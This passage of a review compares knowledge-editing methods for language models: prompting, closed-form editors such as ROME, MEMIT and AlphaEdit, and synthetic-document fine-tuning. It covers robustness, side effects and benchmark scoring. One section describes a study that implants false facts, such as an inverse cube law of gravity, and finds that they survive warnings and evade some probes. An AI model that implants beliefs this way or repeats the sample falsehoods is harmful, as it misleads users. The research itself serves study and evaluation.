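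The prompted fact's low score is also hard to interpret, because Huang and colleagues don't say whether the fact stays in the prompt during the denials. If it does, the model changed its answer even though the fact was still there. If it doesn't, the later rounds test an unedited model that originally got the fact wrong. GRACE's low score is ambiguous too, because the denial may have kept its gate from applying the edit.

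### False facts with a story behind them

Slocum and colleagues used longer challenges, a larger model and a different kind of edit. They implanted 24 false facts, each with its long supporting description, one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They sorted the facts into four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
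| Before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of a particular event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic scientific or historical knowledge |

The study compared three methods, one of which was prompting. For this method, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts meant to be as convincing as possible, and the study used the one that worked best. This gives in-context editing a better chance than the single statement in HalluEditBench. Pasting the whole description into the system prompt worked less well, as did a longer prompt containing 20 earlier exchanges, 8 of which supported the false fact.

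AlphaEdit, the closed-form editor, needs a subject and a short answer to replace, so the researchers split each description into single-sentence claims and had Claude 4 Sonnet rewrite them in that form. Some facts fit the form poorly, such as the invented result of Kansas's 2022 abortion vote. "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" is short but doesn't identify the amendment. A fuller sentence puts more text before the token AlphaEdit takes its key from, so the edit also becomes attached to that text. Writing many more versions of each claim didn't reliably help.

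The third method was synthetic document fine-tuning, with the usual 40,000 documents per fact.

### Using a fact that the question doesn't mention

Slocum and colleagues tested indirect use in three ways. They gave the model practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven after an edit that raised the usual baking temperature for cakes. They asked about consequences, such as safety rules in commercial bakeries. They asked for rough numerical estimates that depend on the fact. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each response fitted the false fact or the true one.

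Both prompting and document training led the model to use the false facts widely, though less so for egregious ones. AlphaEdit mostly failed to do this. One of the false facts was a made-up theory that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether a finance degree should include neuroscience, the prompted and document-trained models both recommended it and cited the invented research. The AlphaEdit model gave general arguments for both options and didn't mention the theory. Prompting and document training also worked as well for questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as for questions in English.

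The judge's scores leave out ambiguous responses. If 45 of 100 responses fit the false fact, 15 fit the true one and 40 are unclear, the score is 75%. For events after the training data ends, the unedited model declined to answer about half of the open-ended questions, compared with 20% for the document-trained model. The unedited model's remaining answers often matched the false version, because the researchers had chosen real events that were surprising, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria. High scores in this grade are therefore weak evidence that an edit worked.

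### Instructions to doubt, critique and debate

In the first challenge, the system prompt told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and asked it to answer from common sense and first principles. In another, the model had to find what was false in a passage that supported the implanted fact. In the last, Claude 4 Sonnet spent four turns arguing against the fact and pointing out contradictions.

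Prompted models affirmed the prompted facts much less often under the instruction to doubt, and often abandoned them in the debate. The instruction's claim that the model has been fine-tuned is false for a prompted model, but the request to use common sense still gives the model a reason to disregard the system prompt and return to what it learned in training.

Models mostly kept the facts they had learned from documents. The instruction to doubt lowered scores only slightly, and the models usually failed to spot the false claim in the supporting passage. In the debates, they often defended the claim with details from the invented description. The main exceptions were egregious facts. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a passage about it. Results on one test of a fact can therefore be a poor guide to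 results on other tests.

Slocum and colleagues say that AlphaEdit also fails under pressure, but this is probably weak evidence about how its edits respond to pressure, because AlphaEdit often implanted only part of a description and left the model with no coherent account to maintain. To measure how well the edits resist argument, they would need to test only facts that the edited model asserted before the argument began.

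To check whether the document-trained models were just playing along with the false fact, the researchers told an unedited model to pretend that a fact was true. It did well on ordinary questions but much worse when also told to scrutinise its reasoning. The document-trained models didn't show this drop, which is good evidence that they weren't just pretending.

Adding a persuasive system prompt to a document-trained model made little difference for facts in the middle grades but substantially reduced agreement with egregious ones, so combining the two methods doesn't reliably make an edit stronger.

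### How far document training holds

Longer reasoning didn't help models find the errors. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model that can reason at length before answering. Varying the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens had a negligible effect on its answers, even though it was instructed to look for contradictions. The model changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. Today's stronger models have had much more training in this kind of reasoning, so the result may not apply to them.

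Warnings during training didn't help much either. The researchers put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. This weakened only the egregious facts, even when the notice listed the false claims. Instructions to pretend had a much larger effect. When the training conversations told the model to pretend the fact was true, it didn't keep the fact after the researchers removed the instruction. So whether a model keeps a fact depends on how the training presents it, and a simple denial may not stop the model from keeping it.

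The probability that the unedited model gives to a false fact predicts well whether training will implant it. Measured with multiple-choice questions, this probability explained about 60% of the variation in most scores. For one egregious false fact, training repeatedly on 2,000 documents instead of once on 40,000 lowered the score on open-ended questions from 80% to 50%.

The researchers also looked for signs of belief inside the model using probes, simple classifiers trained on hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. These tended to classify both prompted and document-trained facts as true, so they don't predict whether a fact will survive an argument. A stricter probe, trained to pick out implanted falsehoods on Llama 3.1 8B, identified most of them but missed all the document-trained facts about events after the model's training cutoff and three of the five about earlier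 events.

### Firm edits in one study, weak edits in the other

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect a closed-form edit:

| | HalluEditBench | *Believe It or Not* |
|---|---|---|
| Edits | True corrections, one short fact each | False claims with a detailed story |
| Models in the main tests | 7 to 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| Closed-form editors | ROME and MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
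| Prompted fact | One statement | Best of 20 system prompts |
| Challenge | The same denial, up to ten times | Instruction to doubt, critique, four turns of argument |
| Answer that counts as success | "Yes" to a question naming the new answer | Free text that fits the false fact |

The type of fact probably explains much of the disagreement. A closed-form editor links a subject to a short answer, which is all that a correction in HalluEditBench needs. A story about baking temperatures or financial markets has many connected parts, and an editor that changes them one by one can leave them inconsistent. The HalluEditBench corrections are also true, and the models already answered some forms of the questions correctly, so their training may have partly supported the new answers.

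How robust an edit appears also depends on the test, because saying "Yes" to a question that contains the answer is easier than defending a claim against someone who gives reasons. The ROME and MEMIT results show that edits can survive repeated, unexplained denials on some models, but not that the same edits would survive an argument.

Model size is a less convincing explanation, though neither study rules it out. Slocum and colleagues found that document training worked as well or better on larger models, but they didn't run the same comparison for AlphaEdit. Testing single-fact ROME or MEMIT edits on a 70-billion-parameter model against reasoned objections would help separate these explanations, but neither study did this.

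The results for LoRA also look contradictory. LoRA held up poorly in HalluEditBench, yet Slocum and colleagues used LoRA adapters for their document training. The training text probably explains the difference, since a single fact gives the model far less support than thousands of varied documents.

Despite their differences, the two studies support the same conclusion about prompted facts. *Believe It or Not* provides the stronger evidence, because its system prompts were persuasive and its challenges did not depend on a "Yes".

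### Edited facts against opposing documents

A model with a search tool may retrieve an article that contradicts an edit. For closed-form edits, the tests closest to this situation are by Park and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues. Both groups only mentioned the old answer, without calling the new one wrong, and even that often weakened the edit.

Slocum and colleagues tested opposing documents more directly with Context Comparison, in which the model reads two full descriptions, one where the implanted fact is true and one where it is false, and decides which is more likely to be right. Models that had learned the fact through document training often still chose the description in which it was true. Larger models favored the implanted fact at least as strongly as smaller ones, and longer reasoning had little effect on Qwen3-32B's choice. Scores varied between model families and were sometimes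 about 20 points lower for Gemma 3 and for Qwen 3 without reasoning.

This test is probably easier than one where the model reads only an opposing article, because the model also reads a description that supports the edit. The test also isn't a fair measure of prompting, because the researchers used it to choose the best system prompt. It is still unclear how facts added by closed-form editing, prompting and training on documents compare when a search returns only contrary evidence.

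### How editing changes the use of evidence on other facts

Weight edits may also affect how a model treats documents about unedited facts. In the September preprint *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after 1,000 CounterFact edits. The main test used 174 facts that the original model knew well and that shared no subject with the edits.

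Each question came with a passage *c*. Anand compared the answer that the unedited model remembered, *y*_mem, with an alternative, *y*_alt:

$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}}\mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}}\mid q,c)$$

A positive *M* means the model gives the alternative a higher probability than the remembered answer. If those probabilities are 0.20 and 0.05, *M* is log 4, or about 1.4.

One passage supported the remembered answer. The other three supported the alternative and differed only in whether they framed it as a genuine update, a plain false claim or a claim with unsupported authority. The test therefore measures whether the model responds to how a passage presents a claim, which is only part of judging whether evidence is good.

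Anand's two main measures were the spread of scores across facts and the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). A smaller spread means the model treats different facts more alike, which isn't necessarily harmful. AURC measures whether the model is most confident when it is right. It is the average error rate as the model answers more and more decisions, starting with those it is most confident about.

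Suppose two models each get three of four decisions right, answering in order from most to least confident. If the error is the least confident decision, the error rates after one, two, three and four answers are 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which average 0.06. If the error is the most confident one, they are 1, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.25, which average 0.52. The model with the lower average, or AURC, can avoid its mistake by declining to answer when its confidence is low.

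The table shows the results after 1,000 edits. MMLU is a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. The spread comes from the passages with plain false claims. "Matched noise" is a random weight change about as large as the gentle LoRA edit.

| Weight change | MMLU (%) | Perplexity | Spread relative to unedited model | Increase in AURC |
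|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.75 | 9.80 | 1.00 | 0.000 |
| Matched noise | 62.50 | 9.90 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 28.96 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00 | 39.23 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.70 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

AURC can rise because a model makes more errors or because its confidence becomes a less accurate guide to which decisions are reliable. The rise here seems to come largely from the second cause, since error on the most confident quarter of decisions went from 21.7% to 34.2% while overall error rose much less. Editing also shifted which source the model relied on, typically toward its memory after the gentle LoRA edits and toward the passage after MEMIT.

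### Whether this is just general damage

Anand calls gentle LoRA the cleanest case because its MMLU score didn't change. But every MMLU score in the study is a multiple of 0.25 points, which suggests a test of only 400 questions. The standard error would then be about 2.4 points, so a small loss of ability could go unnoticed. Perplexity also almost tripled.

To test the effect of general damage alone, Anand added random noise at five strengths. The strongest noise raised perplexity to 25.97, close to gentle LoRA's level, and increased AURC by 0.088, about four-fifths of LoRA's increase. It also lowered MMLU to 37.25%, so its damage isn't equivalent to LoRA's. MEMIT is more convincing evidence of an effect beyond general damage, because it increased AURC by more than the strongest noise did, with only a small rise in perplexity and a loss of about two points on MMLU.

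A separate comparison was between MEMIT and noise that left the model slightly worse on MMLU, at 56.5%. The noise reproduced most of the typical shift towards trusting the passage, but much less of the loss of spread. For plain false claims, the ratio was 0.37 lower with MEMIT (95% interval 0.28 to 0.45).

Repeating the tests without an edit gave the same results, so the procedure wasn't creating the change. Anand also trained edits towards the answers to other facts, but this control was less conclusive. After 100 aggressive LoRA edits, the mismatched answers reduced the spread about as much as the proper ones did, which suggests that fine-tuning itself was responsible. After 1,000 edits, the mismatched versions damaged the model too much for a useful comparison. The study therefore shows that these weight changes do more harm than random ones, but not that storing new facts causes the harm.

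The finding held in several variations. With gentle LoRA, AURC rose by 0.118 when the edited and tested facts shared neither subjects nor relations, by 0.135 with paraphrased questions and by 0.074 on a small set of 66 zsRE facts. On Mistral-7B, making the same 1,000 edits in three orders gave increases of 0.047, 0.090 and 0.149. The size of the effect on Mistral is very uncertain.

MEMIT's effect also can't be traced to one of the five layers it edits. Applying the change to any single layer left the spread almost the same, and removing any one layer from the full edit recovered only about half the loss.

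### Consequences for retrieval

Anand then tested the models with a search system that returned a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one for each question. Every model got the same documents, so differences in accuracy came from how the models used them. The unedited model was right 59.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% after gentle LoRA and 45.4% after MEMIT. Real searches would usually return documents that conflict less, so most users would probably see smaller losses.

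The AURC results predicted which models would do worse at retrieval, but they were less useful for predicting individual mistakes. The edited model's scores predicted fairly well which facts it would get wrong after gentle LoRA, but after MEMIT they were little better than chance and less useful than the original model's confidence.

AlphaEdit's accuracy fell to 2.9%, but its MMLU score was already close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the drop doesn't show how well the edited model weighs evidence. MEMIT and aggressive LoRA also reduced Mistral to roughly chance on MMLU. Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. Anand attributes these collapses to the editors' published settings. However, for the closed-form editors, the study estimated the statistics that protect existing knowledge from 20,000 text samples instead of 100,000, which may have contributed.

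The study tested only editors that change weights. A fact in the prompt or in an external store can still mislead a model, but removing the fact restores the original model, including how much it relies on documents about other subjects.

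## Why studies rank the same methods differently

Ma and colleagues found that IKE gave the new answer to 99.7% of direct prompts from CounterFact on Llama-2-7B-chat. Park and colleagues used edits from the same dataset to test IKE on Llama-3-8B-Instruct for the CHED benchmark, and it succeeded on 0.4%. MEND scored 55.6% in the first study and 1.8% in the second. The two groups differed in how many edits they made, how they set up the methods and what they counted as a success.

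### What separates 99.7% from 0.4%

Ma and colleagues made one edit at a time and looked for the new answer in the first sentence of the output. Park and colleagues made 1,000 edits and scored up to 50 tokens under CHED's strict rule, by which an output also fails if it mentions the old answer. Park and colleagues don't describe IKE's prompt or say whether it held one edit or many.

In an appendix to the CHED paper, Park and colleagues isolate the effect of scoring by evaluating both methods under their own rule and an older one. The older rule counts an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old answer. The table shows the results in percent.

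| Method | Scoring rule | Direct prompt | Paraphrases | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | New answer more probable | 51.5 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
| MEND | Generated text | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| IKE | New answer more probable | 68.8 | 72.5 | 80.3 |
| IKE | Generated text | 0.4 | 0.3 | 37.7 |

MEND's scores under the older rule are all close to 50%, which is what choosing between the two answers at random would give. In generated text, its locality is 1.3%, compared with 48.1% for the unedited model. The 1,000 edits therefore seem to have broken the model, so MEND would do badly under any scoring rule. MEND also collapsed in the sequential tests of *The Mirage of Model Editing* under both a lenient and a strict rule, which supports this explanation.

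IKE's drop from 68.8% to 0.4% under the change of rule is harder to explain, because IKE leaves the weights alone and its locality in generated text is still 37.7%. Scoring generated text can't be the whole cause, since Ma and colleagues did that too. The newer model and the longer output don't explain the drop either, because He and colleagues let Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write up to 50 tokens, and IKE answered 95.9% of direct zsRE questions correctly.

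The remaining possible explanations are the ban on the old answer and the way IKE was set up. The ban alone probably doesn't explain IKE's low score. In CHED, the unedited model passed the same strict rule 40.1% of the time when the sentence before the prompt merely contained the new answer. A prompt that states the new fact outright should do better than that, yet IKE did worse than the unedited model with no context (1.3%). Most likely, IKE's prompt did not present the relevant fact in a usable way, perhaps because many edits shared the same prompt. Separate figures for how often the new and old answers appeared would help settle this.

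### One output under four scoring rules

Park and colleagues give examples of edited models that start with the new answer and then return to the old one. In one, the edit moves Melilla, a Spanish city on the African coast, from Africa to Europe. The model completed "Melilla is a part of the continent of" with "Europe, and is located in the northernmost part of Africa". Assuming that the model always outputs its most probable token, the four common rules give these results:

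| Rule | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable than the old one | Pass | "Europe" was the model's first choice |
| Token match, with the correct answer fed in | 100% | The answer is one token, and the model predicted it |
| New answer present in generated text | Pass | The text contains "Europe" |
| New answer present and old answer absent | Fail | The text also contains "Africa" |

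The first rule compares only two answers. If the model gives "Europe" a probability of 2%, "Africa" 1% and some unrelated word 60%, the edit passes even though the model would write neither continent.

The second rule, which is usual for zsRE, checks the new answer token by token. If its tokens are *y*₁, …, *y*ₘ and the prompt is *x*, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_{y}\,p(y\mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}) = y_t\big]$$

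Under teacher forcing, a normal part of training, the model always sees the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. In a test, this reveals part of the answer. Suppose an edit changes a journalist's employer to the New York Times, but the model would have answered "CNN". It gets the first token wrong, but then it is given "New" and predicts "York", and is given "New York" and predicts "Times". It scores two out of three, even though it would not have named the newspaper on its own.

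Checking whether generated text contains the new answer avoids this problem but can count accidental matches as successes. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) describes a prompt that asks where the politician Alcide De Gasperi worked, with "Rome" as the expected answer. The model wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament and later mentioned that he was born in Rome, which counted as a success. People who checked 200 outputs found that such false matches became more common beyond about 30 tokens.

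Banning the old answer causes the opposite error. One of Park and colleagues' edits changes the actor Jalil Lespert's mother tongue from French to Dutch. The model wrote "Dutch", then added that he also has a good understanding of French. The two statements are compatible, but the edit counts as a failure because the output mentions French.

The choice of scoring rule can change which method scores highest. Pohl and colleagues made 16 edits at a time to GPT-J and scored the same CounterFact questions in three ways. Their prompted editor puts all 16 facts before the question, and their retrieval-based editor adds only the four that seem closest to it. The table shows accuracy in percent.

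| Rule | Prompted | Retrieved | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New answer more probable | 79.4 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Token match | 39.1 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Present in generated text | 51.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

MEMIT ranks first under the scoring rule normally used with CounterFact, last on token matching and third on generated text. The unedited model scores well above zero because some questions test facts that should stay the same.

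### How scores fall in free generation

*The Mirage of Model Editing* measured how far editors' success rates fall when a model has to write its own answer. Its dataset, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and the researchers scored each model only on questions it had got wrong before editing. With one edit at a time on Llama-2-7B-chat, six editors averaged 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. Scores also fell on two existing editing datasets, so the new questions are not the main reason for the drop. The average over three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

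To find the causes, the researchers made single edits to Llama-3-8B using 3,000 QAEdit questions. The table combines their experiments into one sequence, starting with the usual test and adding one change in each later row. WISE stores edits in a side memory and uses a router to determine when to consult it.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt, teacher forcing, token match | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
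| Adds "Please answer the question" | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model writes its own answer | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

In every row but the last, the test cuts the output to the length of the correct answer. Removing that cut reduces success more than any other change for every method except GRACE, which loses most of its successes as soon as the prompt includes an instruction. GRACE also drops from second place to last, which fits the earlier evidence that its gate rarely opens for a changed prompt.

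How much each change affects the score depends on the order of the changes. Without the instruction, FT-M still scored 100% when the edited model generated its own answers and the test truncated them, but only 20.2% when generation continued until the model stopped on its own. The instruction makes the edit harder to trigger but also helps the model finish its answer.

Some of the last drop occurs because edited models learn the fact but don't stop after stating it. They often repeated the right answer or added something irrelevant or false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge was instructed to mark repeated answers as incorrect, so a model that wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" several times failed even when he was the right answer. The same output would pass under CHED's rule, which is also strict but counts repetition against a separate fluency score.

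Weight edits and memory editors score lower under the evaluation rules in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. The paper did not test in-context editing, so its results don't show how much scores for prompted facts would drop under the same rules.

### A thousand edits, together or in sequence

The number of edits also changes the results. The same researchers made 1,000 QAEdit edits one after another and scored free generation. FT-M averaged 40.5% across three models, and the other methods averaged about 3%. The paper reports 9.3% for the other methods, but its results table shows that this figure includes FT-M. Models edited with FT-M answered at most 20.4% of unrelated questions correctly. GRACE preserved all of those answers, but only about 2% of its edits worked.

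When MEMIT received five batches of 20 edits, the first batch worked well initially but lost much of its effect as later batches were added. The later batches were also less successful when first applied. MEMIT did best when it received all its edits at once, because it then calculates a weight change that accounts for all of them. FT-M did best with one edit at a time. A study that gives both methods the same batch size will therefore favour one of them.

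Even so, neither method reached 30% after 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B at any batch size, whereas MEMIT scored 90.9% on direct prompts after 1,000 edits in CHED. The questions, scoring, version of Llama 3 and tuning all differ. Park and colleagues tried several combinations of layers for MEMIT and kept the one that best balanced edit success, general ability and fluency.

Prompted edits are limited by how many fit in the prompt. Pohl and colleagues tested batches of 1, 16, 64, 512 and 2,048 edits on GPT-J and GPT-2 XL. At small batch sizes, the prompted and retrieval-based editors generally beat MEMIT on MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which test an edit's consequences. With 16 edits on GPT-J, the retrieval-based editor scored 21.3% on MQuAKE, the prompted one 19.8% and MEMIT 15.3%. Their lead was less secure on RippleEdits, where the prompted editor beat MEMIT by only 0.3 points on GPT-J and trailed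 it on GPT-2 XL. The unedited model beat every editor on RippleEdits when generated text was scored. The benchmark includes questions that check whether the model has forgotten something, all of which an unedited model gets right.

Beyond 64 edits, the prompted editor's accuracy fell sharply on zsRE and CounterFact because the facts no longer all fitted in the prompt and the software cut off the excess. Its accuracy didn't fall this way on MQuAKE and RippleEdits, where its scores were already close to or below the unedited model's. MEMIT kept more of its accuracy as edits increased and led on CounterFact, although the scoring rule helped it there.

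Longer context windows can hold sets of edited facts that shorter ones would cut off. GPT-2 XL has a window of 1,024 tokens and GPT-J has one of 2,048. At 15 tokens per fact, 64 facts take up 960 tokens and 2,048 facts take up about 31,000. Llama 3.1 has a window of 128,000 tokens, enough for roughly 8,500 such facts, or far fewer if each one needs its own demonstrations.

But a fact that fits in the prompt can still be hard to find among thousands of others. The retrieval-based editor also generally became less accurate as the number of edits grew, even though it never put more than four facts in the prompt. Putting many facts in the prompt also lowered the model's scores on unrelated tasks, such as predicting the last word of a passage. Pohl and colleagues tested only small, old models, so it is still unknown how well a current model would pick out one edit from several thousand in its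 prompt.

Their LoRA results are another reason to be careful about tuning. They chose LoRA's settings for batches of 16, and at that size it beat the other editors on RippleEdits with GPT-J. For most larger batches its accuracy fell steeply, and it damaged general language ability more than any other editor did.

### All the families in one benchmark

He and colleagues compared twelve editors with their own retrieval method, SCR, under the same rules. The models wrote their own answers, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether each one meant the same as the correct answer. The table shows selected results, in percent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after all the zsRE edits were applied in sequence. "Fact in prompt" is an in-context editor without IKE's demonstrations. "Consequences" covers other names for the subject, reversed questions and questions that need an extra reasoning step.

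| Method | Direct prompt | Reworded prompt | Unrelated questions | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 2.7 | 2.4 | 14.3 | 3.7 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 69.5 | 55.5 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| GRACE | 60.3 | 2.7 | 10.9 | 3.3 |
| IKE | 95.9 | 97.7 | 4.7 | 52.4 |
| Fact in prompt | 74.8 | 72.8 | 27.9 | 53.8 |
| SCR | 84.4 | 75.6 | 16.0 | 46.4 |

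The two in-context editors had an advantage that is not visible in the table. They always received the fact that the question was about, however many edits had come before, which He and colleagues acknowledge is idealised. For these editors, the sequential test is the same as a test of single edits. In a separate experiment on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, their scores for single and sequential edits were identical.

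SCR is the fairer comparison with weight edits because it had to search a store of all the facts. It still beat AlphaEdit, the only weight editor that kept working after hundreds of edits, on every measure in the table. On the false facts about popular subjects, SCR succeeded on 88.2% of direct prompts and AlphaEdit on 30.5%.

The number of edits explains much of the weight editors' collapse, but not all of their low scores. On the DeepSeek model, with one edit at a time, ROME and MEND each succeeded on 36% of direct zsRE prompts and AlphaEdit on 43%. After 100 edits, ROME's success rate had fallen to 1% and MEND's to zero, while AlphaEdit's had risen slightly to 46%.

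Even the two in-context editors don't always rank in the same order. IKE did better than the plain fact on Llama-3.1 in the table, but on Mistral-7B it succeeded on 71.3% of direct prompts, compared with 86.9% for the plain fact. IKE also answered fewer unrelated questions correctly on every model, so which method has the higher average can depend on which measures are included.

The form of the edit also matters. For a dataset of news-like events, He and colleagues gave the prompted and retrieval-based editors the original descriptions, but had GPT-4o break each description into triples for the weight editors. After sequential edits, Llama-3.1 answered 53.0% of questions about the events correctly with SCR and 14.2% with AlphaEdit. Some of that gap may be due to information lost in the conversion to triples.

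Studies also report different amounts of damage from the same method. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, the DeepSeek model averaged 53.1% on mathematics tests, almost the same as its 53.5% before editing. Anand found that 1,000 AlphaEdit edits reduced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to near chance on MMLU. The models, tests and numbers of edits all differ, so neither result shows whether AlphaEdit is safe in general.

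### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

A fair comparison between families would use the same conditions for every method:

- The same model, prompt format and questions, with the unedited model's score alongside. HalluEditBench and QAEdit also leave out questions that the model could already answer.
- The same number of edits, with results for edits made together and for edits made in sequence.
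- The same pool of facts. If a weight editor has to store 1,000 edits, a prompted or retrieval-based editor should have to find the right one among the same 1,000.
- The same output length and scoring rule, with separate figures for the new answer, the old answer and unrelated questions.
- The same amount of tuning for each method, on edits that are not part of the test.
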